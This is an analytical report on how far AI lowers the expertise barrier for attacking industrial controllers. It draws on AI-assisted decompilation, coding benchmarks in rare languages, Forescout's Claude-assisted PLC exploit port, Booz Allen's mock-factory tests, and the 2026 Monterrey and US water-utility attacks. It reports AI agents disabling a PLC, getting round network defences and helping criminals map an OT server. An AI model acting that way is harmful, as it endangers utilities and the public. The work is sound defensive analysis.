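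Even when decompiled code matches the original byte for byte, people still have to judge how it is written. Lewis's *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* describes where AI did and did not help with a snowboarding game. In a passage that the software developer Willison (2025) quotes, Lewis writes that a good match should also look like something a programmer of that era would plausibly have written, which comparing bytes cannot measure.

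On 15 October 2026 decomp.dev announced that it was closing. Its administrator accepted that AI speeds up decompilation significantly, given "the right guidance, human input, and code reviews", but wrote that AI had broken the community. The administrator complained that people were taking unfinished volunteer projects, completing them with AI and contributing little in return. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) reports the same complaint about "bad actors". *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026) reports that other communities have given up altogether.

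The administrator also wrote in the notice that anyone with an AI subscription can now make a port that works at a basic level, and that people often raced to release barely functional ones while volunteers were still decompiling the game.

Byte comparison cannot prevent this, because a version for a different processor should have different machine code. Heumann's team had hoped to make the game run on Linux, on Macs and in a web browser, so it did not treat every departure from the original as a mistake. It later postponed those plans and concentrated on reproducing the original behaviour. The games are therefore strong evidence that AI makes unfamiliar programs cheaper to understand, but weaker evidence that it makes reliable ports cheap.

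### How much skill models lose in rare languages

Game decompilers usually write C or C++, which have large amounts of public code. Some niche platforms need a language with very little.

Researchers measure the difference by giving a model the same tasks in several languages. In 2022, Federico Cassano and colleagues made this easier by releasing MultiPL-E, a benchmark that translates two sets of short Python problems, with their tests, into 18 other languages, and later versions cover more.

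In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) took problems from MultiPL-E, added 227 harder ones and translated them all into Gleam and MoonBit, two new languages with hardly any public code. The table shows the share of the harder problems that each model solved on the first attempt, averaged over ten runs.

| Language | Public GitHub projects | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
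|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 77.7% | 88.9% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59.3% | 86.4% |
| R | 981,000 | 55.0% | 80.1% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65.4% | 69.1% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 53.8% | 84.0% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32.3% | 52.1% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 0.9% | 1.1% |

Both models kept much of their skill in languages with a hundredth as much public code as Python, but lost nearly all of it in Gleam and MoonBit. The models are old and had to answer without running any code, so the table shows how skill depends on familiarity, not what AI can do now.

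The amount of public code only partly explains how well a model performs in a language. GPT-4o did better in Lua than in R on all three sets of problems, although R has nearly twice as many projects. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua benefits from its resemblance to Python. But o3-mini did better in R on the harder problems, so this resemblance does not always put Lua ahead.

In Gleam and MoonBit, most of the models' failures were code that broke the language's grammar rules. These errors made up about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures in the two languages and 90% of o3-mini's in Gleam. In better-known languages the share was typically below 10%, though it was about 30% in Java.

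A shortage of tests makes the problem worse. Giagnorio and colleagues asked ChatGPT to draft tests in the two new languages but had to correct them heavily because it did not know the languages well enough. Many rare languages belong to companies that use them internally, so outsiders have no code to learn from or tests to run. The same could be true of a controller maker's private programming language.

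COBOL is old and widely used, but companies keep most of the code in-house. Dau and colleagues collected 40,829 different COBOL files from public projects. Many would not compile because parts were missing or the code was in an outdated dialect. After up to three rounds of AI repair, 31,492 of the files (about 77%) compiled, and these contain 38.4 million tokens in total. StarCoder2, a general coding model, was trained on at least 3.3 trillion tokens of code, more than 80,000 times as much.

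GPT-4o solved at most 16.4% of the problems in COBOLEval, a COBOL version of one of the Python sets in MultiPL-E. In Giagnorio and colleagues' test, it solved 91.2% of nearly the same problems in Python. COBOL-Coder, a specially trained model, solved 49.3% of COBOLEval, so extra training narrowed the gap but left it large.

### What documentation and a compiler restore

Giving a model the manual helps less than showing it similar code. When Giagnorio and colleagues added relevant passages from the official documentation to each question, grammar errors fell by 8.9%. Five examples of similar code reduced them by 15.4%. With the examples, GPT-4o's score on one easy set of problems in Gleam rose from 7.6% to 15.5%. Training open models further on the available code helped more, bringing their scores close to 15% on the harder problems. Scores passed 25% only when the researchers also transferred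 the ability to follow instructions from a related model.

Examples help more when the new language resembles a familiar one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) tested languages including Pyth, a compressed relative of Python. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reports that examples raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%.

Sharma and Chopra chose languages with no such relative. The languages' inventors made them awkward on purpose. A Brainfuck program uses only eight commands, and a Whitespace program consists of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python but almost none of them in the obscure languages, even with full documentation. Three worked examples raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

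Access to a working interpreter, the program that runs the code, changed the result. Feedback from five attempts raised GPT-5.4's score only to 6.2% in Brainfuck and 11.2% in Befunge-98, where the code runs across a two-dimensional grid. The *EsoLang-Bench* website listed 13.8% as the best result for a coding agent in Brainfuck. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) then let agents keep their files between problems and run unlimited experiments. Each agent had up to three chances to submit a solution.

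| Language | GPT-5.4 with documentation only | GPT-5.4 as an agent with an interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5% | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2.5% | 98.8% |

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck code instead of writing it directly, then ran the result and corrected the Python. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited this, GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score fell from 79 out of 80 problems to 29, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27. Even these lower scores were far above GPT-5.4's score with five attempts, so the freedom to experiment also helped.

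Weaker agents gained much less. Averaged over the four languages, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 24.7% and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%. Allowing Haiku more test runs made little difference. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test with ordinary Python projects, all six agents in the study had scored within 6.6 points of one another.

Some of the weaker agents improved greatly when they received working software instead of advice. With a written description of the successful strategy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems. With a small library of helper code that contained no solutions, it solved 64. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the advice and to 53 with the library, while Haiku still scored near the bottom. This supports the earlier argument about shared tools, but only for users who can apply them.

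These results do not transfer directly to old business languages or industrial equipment, because the problems are short and the interpreter checks every answer exactly and quickly. But they may understate what AI can do, since the languages are harder to write than most real ones and there are newer models than GPT-5.4. A strong agent would probably learn an ordinary rare language quickly if it had the manual and a compiler. Without either, it might do badly despite knowing other languages, as the old scores for Gleam and MoonBit suggest.

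### When a computer cannot check the answer

Decompiled game code can be checked automatically by building it and comparing the result with a copy of the original. The comparison requires no judgement, and another attempt takes a few moments of computing. The owner of business software can often create a similar check from saved records, but an outsider would not have those records.

Comparing files is seldom enough to test a program for a rare physical device, because the correct result may be a pressure that stays within limits. Testing a program for an industrial controller may require that model of controller, the modules attached to it and the machinery it drives. A simulator helps only to the extent that it behaves like the real equipment, and checking that requires the equipment too.

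Failed attempts can also be expensive. Strahan warns that an AI error during a security test could rewrite a controller's firmware, or change its settings so that the plant needs a full safety certification before it can restart. An agent that succeeds elsewhere by making hundreds of harmless mistakes therefore cannot use that method on a working plant.

Heumann's agents produced readable but faulty code until they had something to test it against. Without the equipment, an expert has to find those faults by hand, which adds back part of the cost of skill. The earlier invented example left this out because it treated skill and equipment as separate costs and let AI cut only the cost of skill.

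## Tests of AI on industrial controllers and the work that stayed with people

In a September 2026 report, researchers at the security company Forescout describe using AI to adapt an exploit from one PLC to another. They had the second PLC connected so that they could test each version on it. The report is the closest thing to a public measurement of how much effort it takes to port an exploit to an industrial device.

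The conditions were favourable. The two PLCs are similar models from one manufacturer and contain the same faulty component. The researchers had written a working exploit for the first PLC in an earlier project, and a security notice already listed the second as vulnerable, so the only remaining task was to port the exploit.

A researcher worked over a series of sessions with Anthropic's model Claude, which could examine the firmware (the software built into the device), write programs and run them against the programmable logic controller (PLC). Crashing the PLC was easier than getting it to run instructions the researchers chose, though one session produced a crash exploit that did not work. The second task took much longer. Claude pursued wrong explanations and studied unrelated parts of the firmware, and several sessions reached the limit of how much text the model can consider at once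 before anyone knew why the attempts were failing. The team began with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later switched to the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. An expert repeatedly had to supply information and correct false leads.

The final stage took 8 hours 32 minutes of session time, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model fees. Once the port worked, Claude produced two harmless demonstrations of it within 12 minutes. The researchers then asked for a program to control the PLC remotely, and one of Claude's attempts permanently disabled the device.

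### What the price includes

The headline of Kovacs (2026), *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*, gives the cost but leaves the ruined device to the summary. The $535.74 covers only the cost of using the model in the last stage, not the earlier sessions, the researcher's time, the PLC or the original exploit.

If the researcher attended the whole final session and their time was worth an invented $100 an hour, labour would add $853, for a total of about $1,390. At the $8 margin per attempt from the earlier invented example, an attacker would need about 174 reachable controllers to recover that. But that margin assumed that each success brings in $500, which a criminal may be unable to earn from a controller.

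Forescout also did not have anyone port the same exploit without AI, so the experiment shows what the port cost but not whether AI saved money. Its report concedes that the same researcher might have finished sooner and for less money without AI, and would still have had a working PLC. If so, AI did not lower the porting cost for this expert. A novice could not have done the job with or without AI, because the model could not complete the port without a specialist's help.

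Here the second PLC shared its faulty component with the first, and the old exploit served as a pattern. Porting an exploit to an unrelated device would presumably be harder, since a controller from another manufacturer might offer neither advantage.

Newer models would probably do better, however. Forescout tested two Claude models but names Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of the frontier. GPT-6 Astra, which is newer still, did very well on the reverse-engineering test SRE-Bench. That test measures the kind of skill needed to understand firmware, the task on which Claude lost most of its time.

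Forescout is mainly worried about scale. A human expert can divide work among colleagues, but AI could handle many targets at once and make each additional one cheaper. Twenty ports at the same price would cost about $10,700 in model fees, which is little for a well-funded group. If each port also needed a specialist for eight and a half hours, the twenty would take that person more than four working weeks. The main limit on scale is therefore the need for supervision, which Forescout expects better models to reduce.

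Forescout thinks that, for now, the difficulty, cost and expertise involved will make such exploits less attractive than easier methods. Attackers can often give a PLC orders through the same functions that engineers use, and the recent attacks on exposed controllers at US water plants needed nothing more sophisticated. Forescout still advises owners not to put off dealing with a flaw just because it looks hard to exploit. This makes sense for equipment that stays in use for so long, because a flaw that takes an expert several days to exploit now may take much less time before the owner replaces the device.

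### An attempt to recreate known malware

Jimmy Wylie, a malware analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, tested whether AI could help build industrial malware. Wylie had led the analysis of some of the best-known examples. In posts on the social network Mastodon before the test, Wylie (2026) asked how much AI knows about industrial protocols, whether it really lowers the barrier to entry, and whether it saves development time or solves some problems but creates others, for no net gain.

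Wylie then spent a couple of months "arguing with Claude and Copilot" while building variants of FrostyGoop, known malware that targets industrial devices, and kept notes on what worked. The results became a talk, "Building FrostyGoop With the Help of AI", which Dragos (2026) listed for 24 February 2026 at S4x26, an industrial security conference in Miami.

According to the trade site IIoT World, the conclusion was that AI speeds up the work but does not reduce the expertise required. Somebody still has to build a test set-up, understand the target and design the program for a particular industrial environment. The site used AI tools to help summarise the talks, and Wylie's posts give only the questions, so the reported wording may not be exact.

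That account says AI struggled with proprietary protocols and wrongly gives DNP3, which electricity companies use widely, as an example. DNP3 is a published standard, so if the models had trouble with it, secrecy was not the reason. They may have seen too few examples, or the protocol may be hard to use correctly without a device that responds.

If AI sped up the work without lowering the skill barrier, experts would spend less skilled effort on each new program, but the number of people able to attempt the work would stay roughly the same. This is nearly the opposite of Schneier's fear that AI gives ability to people who never learned the skill.

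### Malware that guessed at the plant

Wylie made the reasoning clearer two months later, in a dispute over someone else's program. On 16 April 2026 the security company Darktrace described malware it called ZionSiphon, which was meant to disrupt Israeli desalination plants and set unsafe chlorine levels. Wylie replied in Dragos' *ZionSiphon* that the malware could not do this. Darktrace's analysis and the news coverage had treated it as one small correction away from working, but Dragos found mistakes throughout and judged it a poor attempt to produce industrial malware with a language model.

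The program looked for desalination software that does not exist. The names were probably a model's guesses, plausible to someone who has never worked in such a plant. Dragos withheld the technical details because it did not want to help the malware's author fix it, but it estimated that the author would still have to study desalination, water treatment and the specific plant. That would easily take months and would probably require breaking into the victim's network to collect information.

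In 2026, Dragos assessed ZionSiphon against a standard from *Understanding ICS Malware* (Wylie, 2025). To count as industrial malware, a program must be able to act on industrial systems, have a malicious purpose and be able to cause harmful effects there. ZionSiphon met only the requirement of malicious purpose.

The case shows what a model may produce for somebody who cannot tell a good answer from an invented one. It is weaker evidence of the best that AI can do, since outsiders do not know which model the author used or how hard the author tried. Analysts also see a biased sample. Dragos often finds such programs in malware collections, and many of them do not work, but a competent attacker would have good reasons to keep a working one out of those collections.

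### Why entering a network is a different problem

Industrial security specialists had separated the two problems long before language models. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) divides a serious industrial attack into two stages. In the first, intruders get into the network and learn about its systems, much as spies would. In the second, they use that knowledge to develop and test an attack on one particular installation, then carry it out.

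The first stage resembles a break-in at any company. The second has no close equivalent in an office, because engineers arrange the equipment around the physical process, and two plants with the same controllers may use them for different things. Suppose an intruder can open and close a valve, which the controller may identify only by a number. The effect of closing it depends on how the plant is built rather than on the controller. It could stop production, set off an automatic shutdown or do nothing because a second pipe carries the flow.

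Process knowledge stays scarce even when knowledge of controllers becomes easy to get, because what a model learns about one plant's valves seldom applies to the next plant, while a PLC's manual applies to every plant that uses that PLC.

How much an attacker needs to know depends on the intended effect. Assante and Lee put simple disruption at the easy end of their scale. Planned manipulation of the process is considerably harder, and being able to attack again afterwards is harder still. An intruder who wants to ruin a batch of medicine without anyone noticing needs to understand the recipe, the sensors and the safeguards, while one who only wants to stop the plant may need very little of this knowledge. Obscurity therefore always gave less protection against crude disruption, so AI has less protection to remove there.

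Owners can also weaken this protection themselves. Intruders can skip the first stage if they already have the information they need from a supplier, or if an owner has connected industrial equipment directly to the internet. Assante and Lee add that much information about a plant's engineering and operations is stored on ordinary company networks, and they urge owners to check what is there. AI can read such documents quickly, but they leave out any changes that nobody recorded.

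### The shortage of equipment that can be broken

An attacker who understands the process still needs something to test the attack on. Assante and Lee write that a significant attack may require buying physical equipment for this, and they suggest that governments could watch for unusual purchases. Testing also takes time, which gives the owner a chance to find the intruder.

An intruder who practises on the victim's own plant risks the kind of expensive error that Strahan warned about. Even searching a network for devices can interrupt communications the plant depends on or make a communication card fail. Forescout lost one PLC because of Claude's mistake, but an intruder who made the same mistake inside a plant would lose the target and alert its owner.

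Such a mistake can still do damage. A saboteur may want a broken controller, and the effect on the plant's customers is the same whether or not the damage was intended. The shortage of test equipment mainly keeps attackers from producing specific effects that they can repeat. Forescout sees a more immediate danger in an AI agent that has permission to work on a physical system and accidentally takes the wrong action.

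The work goes much faster when a laboratory supplies the missing equipment and knowledge. In summer 2025, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate attacks on a physical model of a water treatment plant so that defenders could study them. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* gives PNNL's estimate that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks. When a tool the researchers had prepared failed, Claude found another known way to continue.

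The "several weeks" is an estimate of how long people would have needed, since no second team did the job by hand. The researchers had also built software that turned their plain-language instructions into actions on the network. Anthropic says that it needed PNNL's expertise and equipment to run the experiment, and that PNNL needed the AI model. An ordinary attacker can rent something like that AI model, but PNNL's contribution, which included a working model of a water plant, would be harder to get.

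### What Booz Allen's models did without documents

Later results make Wylie's conclusion look less certain. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test by Booz Allen, a US consulting firm that sells security services. The firm built an isolated mock factory in its Virginia laboratory, with hundreds of office and industrial devices, real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm. Frontier AI models achieved all eight attack goals the firm set them.

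The operators told the models which parts of the network to work in and gave them no code, engineering documents or guidance on industrial equipment. In one run, a model went from the edge of the network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it. The rules required a person to approve any physical action first.

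The methods were ordinary, which is the important point for the question of scarce skill. The models mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords, as a skilled engineer could have done, so they avoided much of the work that had taken Forescout so many hours. The work needed less time and fewer people, because one run combined tasks that used to require several specialists and take days.

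The models also worked out some things that had seemed to require knowledge of the process. One identified a protective relay, a device that cuts the power when it senses an electrical fault, as critical to safety without being told what it was for. Another changed the wrong copy of the operators' display, but when nothing happened it found its mistake and took over the control-room screens. Models can evidently infer from the equipment's behaviour some of what an engineer would look up in a drawing.

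This does not show that the models understood a plant well enough to cause an effect of their choice. Moving an arm is a simple result, but making it spoil products in a way that inspectors would miss would require knowledge of the products and the inspection. In the laboratory, the models could also fail, look at the result and try again without stopping anyone's production, a freedom that a real intruder lacks. Firewalls, separated networks and security software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and on one run a local setting prevented a motor from starting remotely. However, the models often found ways around these obstacles.

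Booz Allen's and Wylie's results can both be right. Wylie used the AI tools of late 2025, nearly a year before Pogorelec's article, which is a long time in this field. The tasks also differed. An agent connected to a live network can learn from each response, but malware that runs on its own must already contain the information it needs, and ZionSiphon contained guesses instead. The experiments with obscure programming languages showed a similar difference between agents that could run their code and models that had only the manual.

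Specialists are also divided. Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, reports that security experts said in November that AI is dramatically lowering the barriers to attacking industrial systems, which used to discourage hackers because attacks took so much expertise and effort. Booz Allen's evidence supports them on general engineering skill, at least for a plant that still has default passwords and accepts commands from anyone who can reach it. In a plant that had fixed both weaknesses, the models would face a problem closer to Forescout's, in which an expert had to help and the practice device was left unusable.

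## Attacks on industrial systems in 2026 and the part AI played

The best-documented use of AI against an industrial operator outside the laboratory is an intrusion at the water and drainage utility of Monterrey, Mexico. Intruders got into its office network in January 2026, during a campaign against Mexican government bodies that lasted from December 2025 to February 2026. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* puts the number of bodies at nine. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruders' files in late February and asked Dragos to help analyse the utility intrusion.

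Dragos examined more than 350 items, mostly AI-written programs. Its report *AI in the Breach* (May 2026) says that Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models sorted the collected data and wrote it up in Spanish. The intruders wanted data and had shown no interest in industrial equipment. While exploring the office network for them, Claude found a server that linked it to the plant's control systems. Claude had not been briefed on industrial equipment, but it identified the server's purpose, rated it a valuable target and read the vendor's documentation. According to VPN Central's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems*, two automated rounds of password guessing failed, and the intruders went back to stealing data. Dragos found no evidence that they reached the control systems.

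AI also saved the intruders time. Claude wrote their 17,000-line main program and kept improving it during the intrusion. A second program went from a basic version to a professional one within two days. Dragos estimates that AI cut this kind of work from days or weeks to hours, though nobody repeated the job without AI for comparison. The methods were already public.

Dragos concludes that current models provide no new industrial capabilities, but also that an intruder now needs less knowledge of operational technology (OT). Both can be true, because what every control engineer knows may be new to a data thief. Protection by obscurity depends on what the attacker knows, so the reduced need for OT knowledge matters more here. A thief who doesn't recognise an industrial server will probably leave it alone. At Monterrey, that protection lasted only hours after the intruders entered the office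 network, and a password then kept them out.

This is one case, and outsiders know its details only because the intruders' files came to light. Dragos adds that it has not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously, though some public discussion had suggested this was already happening. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that preventive measures alone are no longer enough. But it describes a smaller role for the AI than many headlines about the case did.

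### Attacks that needed no exploit

A campaign against programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in the United States did much more damage, but the evidence that AI contributed is much weaker. By March 2026, a group affiliated with Iran was disrupting PLCs in local government, water and energy. The FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four other government bodies described the campaign on 7 April in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

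The attackers looked for controllers that owners had put online without adequate protection. They connected to them with the manufacturer's own engineering software, so they needed no exploit. Some victims suffered interruptions and lost money.

The April advisory reported attacks on Rockwell Automation controllers and warned that the group might also be targeting other makes, including Siemens. On 22 July the FBI, CISA and five other agencies issued an expanded version, which confirmed that the attackers had targeted Siemens and Schneider Electric controllers and described more dangerous interference. At one site, the attackers installed an altered control program that kept the equipment running but overrode instructions meant to keep it within safe limits. The agencies also found changes that disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so a system could become unsafe without its operators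 knowing.

Changes like these suggest that the attackers had some process knowledge. They had first copied the control programs from the devices, and a control program contains a good deal of information about how a plant runs. An outsider can therefore get some of this knowledge from an exposed controller. Neither version of the advisory mentions AI where it describes the attackers' methods.

The same kind of attack had worked in 2023. That November, a group called CyberAv3ngers, which US agencies tie to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, began a campaign that compromised at least 75 Unitronics devices. *IRGC Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023) reports that the devices were on the public internet with default passwords. The attackers had little need for language models, which were far less capable at the time.

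Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traces the group's preparations since then in *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026). In 2023 the group's typical attack put an ideological message on an operator's screen. According to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), the group then spent 18 months building and rotating a set of rented servers equipped with commercial engineering software, and needed no custom malware. It had controlled one of the servers since January 2024, so the preparations began well before the AI agents of 2026 existed. Geller's *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (2026) describes a shift towards sabotaging computers used for safety at targets in the United States and Britain.

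ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) reports that one of the group's servers gained support for another family of industrial products each month from March to June 2026. Adding support in this way lets an attacker extend a campaign from one make of controller to the next, and here it took commercial software and someone able to use it. Siemens, which worked with Unit 42 on the research, said it had found no unknown flaws in its industrial products and that the problem was exposure and configuration.

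In the earlier formula, F was low because the owners had left the controllers open and the manufacturers had already written the software. AI may have helped the group learn to use that software, but an inventory of the group's servers can't show whether it did.

### The disruptions in Minnesota

On 26 and 27 July, attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. *From Warning To Reality* (Nitzsche, 2026) describes what happened in several towns. In Braham (population 1,700), the attack disabled the computer controls and temporarily shut down the well and treatment plant. Staff in Plymouth (population 80,000) disconnected equipment at water towers and sewage pumping stations to stop the attack. Maple Plain declared a local emergency.

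*Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that Braham's operator discovered the problem on a Monday morning, when the pump at the treatment plant wasn't working. The headline of *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) credits the water tower with saving the town. A tower holds enough water to keep the taps running for a while after the pumps stop, so this protection didn't depend on computers.

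Utilities in at least 12 states reported incidents, and some had flooding or had to run their equipment by hand for long periods. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) relays CISA's warning that attackers were locking operators out and that some utilities had told customers to boil their water. CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). That count can't be compared directly with the 75 devices compromised in the 2023 campaign, because some of the targeted systems may not have been compromised.

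The harm to the public was limited. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* reports no confirmed interruption to water supplies, which is consistent with a plant stopping while its water tower kept supplying the town. An NBC News report, summarised by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University, found no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe. In Britain, a similar attack the same weekend took a small power plant offline for four days, according to Nitzsche.

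Several officials told reporters that US intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible for the Minnesota attack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Investigators had not publicly named anyone by the end of July.

Locking an operator out is a crude form of disruption, at the easy end of Assante and Lee's scale. A town can lose control of its treatment plant to an attacker who doesn't know how the plant works.

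Nitzsche, who works for ABB, blames controllers on the public internet, unchanged default passwords and incomplete equipment inventories. Nitzsche argues that these basics matter more than new security products, although ABB sells such products. Utilities that had taken their controllers off the internet were not affected, according to the column. But CISA noted that the targets included organisations with mature security programmes, so a good programme does not guarantee that every controller is out of attackers' reach.

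*CISA Alert* (Gartner, 2026), written for the internet-scanning company Censys, reports that more than 4,100 Rockwell devices, more than 4,100 Siemens controllers of a single series and more than 2,000 Schneider Electric devices were visible on the public internet on 30 July. These are the figures Nitzsche quotes. An attacker able to use the three manufacturers' software would have had over 10,000 devices to try. Some would have had strong passwords, but the figures do not show how many.

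### What the August advisory says about AI

On 19 August, five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency) issued the most direct official statement about AI, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). They describe unnamed attackers who use AI to write attack scripts for Siemens controllers from public information. They judge that this is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working scripts and malicious tools for industrial systems.

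If the judgement is correct, it supports the claim that AI has made scarce industrial expertise easy to obtain. It is also the industrial evidence that Antipov relied on. But the agencies publish no measurements to support it, such as how long the scripts took to write, how skilled the attackers were or what proportion of the scripts worked. The agencies may have good evidence that they cannot release, such as records of the attackers' conversations with a model, but readers outside government have no way to check.

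According to the advisory, the attackers search for exposed controllers that run outdated software or have weak protection, examine them, and refine their scripts against particular models. The agencies think the attackers are preparing to disrupt infrastructure later. SecurityWeek points out that the advisory does not mention any high-impact attack.

Much of what the attackers used was available without AI. They relied on known flaws, poor configuration and weak passwords, and they combined the AI-written code with free software that already communicates with Siemens controllers. The people who wrote that software had therefore supplied some of the expertise the attackers would otherwise have needed. In August, the attackers used AI to turn such material into a usable program quickly. This is generally easier than Forescout's port, which took an expert many hours even with AI.

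The agencies suspect that the attackers were testing their capabilities in some of their activity on exposed controllers. If so, the shortage of test equipment protects common controllers less than rare ones, because owners have left so many common ones exposed where attackers can test on them.

Others have since broadened the agencies' judgement. In a column explaining the July attacks, Nitzsche writes that federal agencies "have confirmed" that attackers use AI, and extends the savings to finding and compromising vulnerable systems. The agencies' sentence is about developing scripts and tools, and their advisory does not connect those scripts to Minnesota. Someone who read only the column could easily conclude that AI helped shut down Braham's treatment plant, but the advisory contains no evidence of that.

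### ZionSiphon and the shortage of know-how

ZionSiphon, the malware that looked for nonexistent desalination software, did no known damage. VPN Central's *ZionSiphon malware appears built to sabotage Israeli water systems* (2026) found no public confirmation of an attack with it as of 20 April. According to Help Net Security, the malware can spread between ordinary computers, but the part meant to interfere with a water plant is unfinished. A mistake also makes the program delete itself before that part runs. The Hacker News (2026) reports that some of the industrial functions were further along than others and that the malware was probably still in development.

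The author could therefore handle the part of the job that involved office computers but not the industrial part. If a language model wrote much of the code, as Dragos believes, part of the reason may be that models are trained on far more code for ordinary computers than for desalination plants.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs drew the opposite conclusion. In a comment published in Manufacturing Business Technology's *Malware Targets Unique Elements of Industrial Control Systems*, he said that AI had cut the time needed to develop industrial malware "from months to days" and cited ZionSiphon as evidence. But ZionSiphon doesn't work, so it isn't evidence of how long working malware takes to develop. Dragos thought ZionSiphon's author still had months of study ahead.

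Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reviewed about 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Most were the usual break-ins, spying and extortion, and only a handful affected machinery. Its researchers wrote that many attempts on industrial automation "appear either timid, lazy, or clumsy". Help Net Security, reporting on the review, argues that the remaining barrier is know-how, since few of the many people who want to wreck a plant understand its machinery well enough.

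The article's best example is an attack on an Israeli food producer, in which an intruder misused the valves of a refrigeration system and destroyed its compressors. Engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system, partly because the replacement compressors did not match the originals. The article contrasts this attack with ZionSiphon, whose author evidently lacked comparable knowledge of desalination. It also describes a sabotage program from 2005 that secretly falsified the results of engineering simulations. Its developers understood nuclear weapons well enough to choose which calculations to falsify, so some attackers had expert knowledge long before AI could supply it.

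Kaspersky's description allows other explanations, however. Only "clumsy" clearly refers to a lack of skill. A timid attacker may understand the plant but fear retaliation, and a lazy one may settle for an easy method that still works, as in Allodi and Massacci's theory. Better access to expertise would do little to change either.

Scanning data has the same ambiguity. Between September and November 2025, Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices, sent to 14,426 addresses in 70 countries. All the attempts to change anything came from one machine. Perhaps few of the people scanning knew what to change, or perhaps most never intended to change anything.

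At Monterrey, Claude recognised which server led to the plant and explained the industrial system to someone who had not known it was there. Help Net Security thinks this shows the barrier starting to fall, but that conflates recognising an industrial system with knowing how to damage it. The intruder in Israel knew how to make a machine destroy itself, and the Monterrey attack did not test whether Claude could have supplied that knowledge.

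AI might well have been able to supply the general knowledge, since how compressors fail is textbook engineering. Local knowledge, such as how that plant had connected its valves, would have had to come from the plant. The article does not report how the intruder in Israel acquired either kind of knowledge, or whether AI was involved.

Kaspersky also expects site-specific knowledge to leak. Industrial companies are giving their engineering problems to public AI models, and Kaspersky's researchers think attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge that accumulates there. This would require an AI company to train on those conversations and the resulting model to reproduce useful details for an attacker. Help Net Security gives no example of either.

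### How to tell AI's effect from exposure

The US attacks are a poor test of protection by obscurity because the controllers were not very obscure. Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric controllers are common in industry, many engineers can program them, and the manufacturers publish manuals. They are niche only compared with office computers. A harder test would involve a controller that few plants use, with a secret protocol and no free software.

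The controllers that attackers reached were open to anyone who found them. AI can save an attacker some effort when a device is on the internet with a default password, but the attack was already possible without it.

A third explanation is that the attackers had a stronger motive. The FBI and its partners think the Iranian campaigns escalated because of Iran's hostilities with the United States and Israel. Attacks would probably have increased in 2026 even if AI had not improved, so the increase alone doesn't show how much AI contributed.

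Comparing common and rare makes of controller would help to separate these explanations. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers used to hit 1% of exposed controllers of common makes each year and 0.1% of those of rare makes. If a war doubled their efforts everywhere, the rates would rise to 2% and 0.2%. If expertise had also become easier to get, the rate for rare makes should grow faster, perhaps tenfold to 1%. Censys's figures show how investigators could count the exposed devices of each make. They would also need the number of victims for each make, which the April and July advisories don't give, although they list the makes that attackers targeted.

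A faster rise among rare makes would still not prove that AI was responsible, since an expert might have published a tool for one of them. Investigators would need other evidence too:

| Evidence | Would suggest AI mattered | Would suggest exposure or motive was enough |
|---|---|---|
| Who carried out the attacks | People with no industrial experience | Groups that had attacked controllers before |
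| Which controllers they reached | Rare makes with little public information | Common makes left open on the internet |
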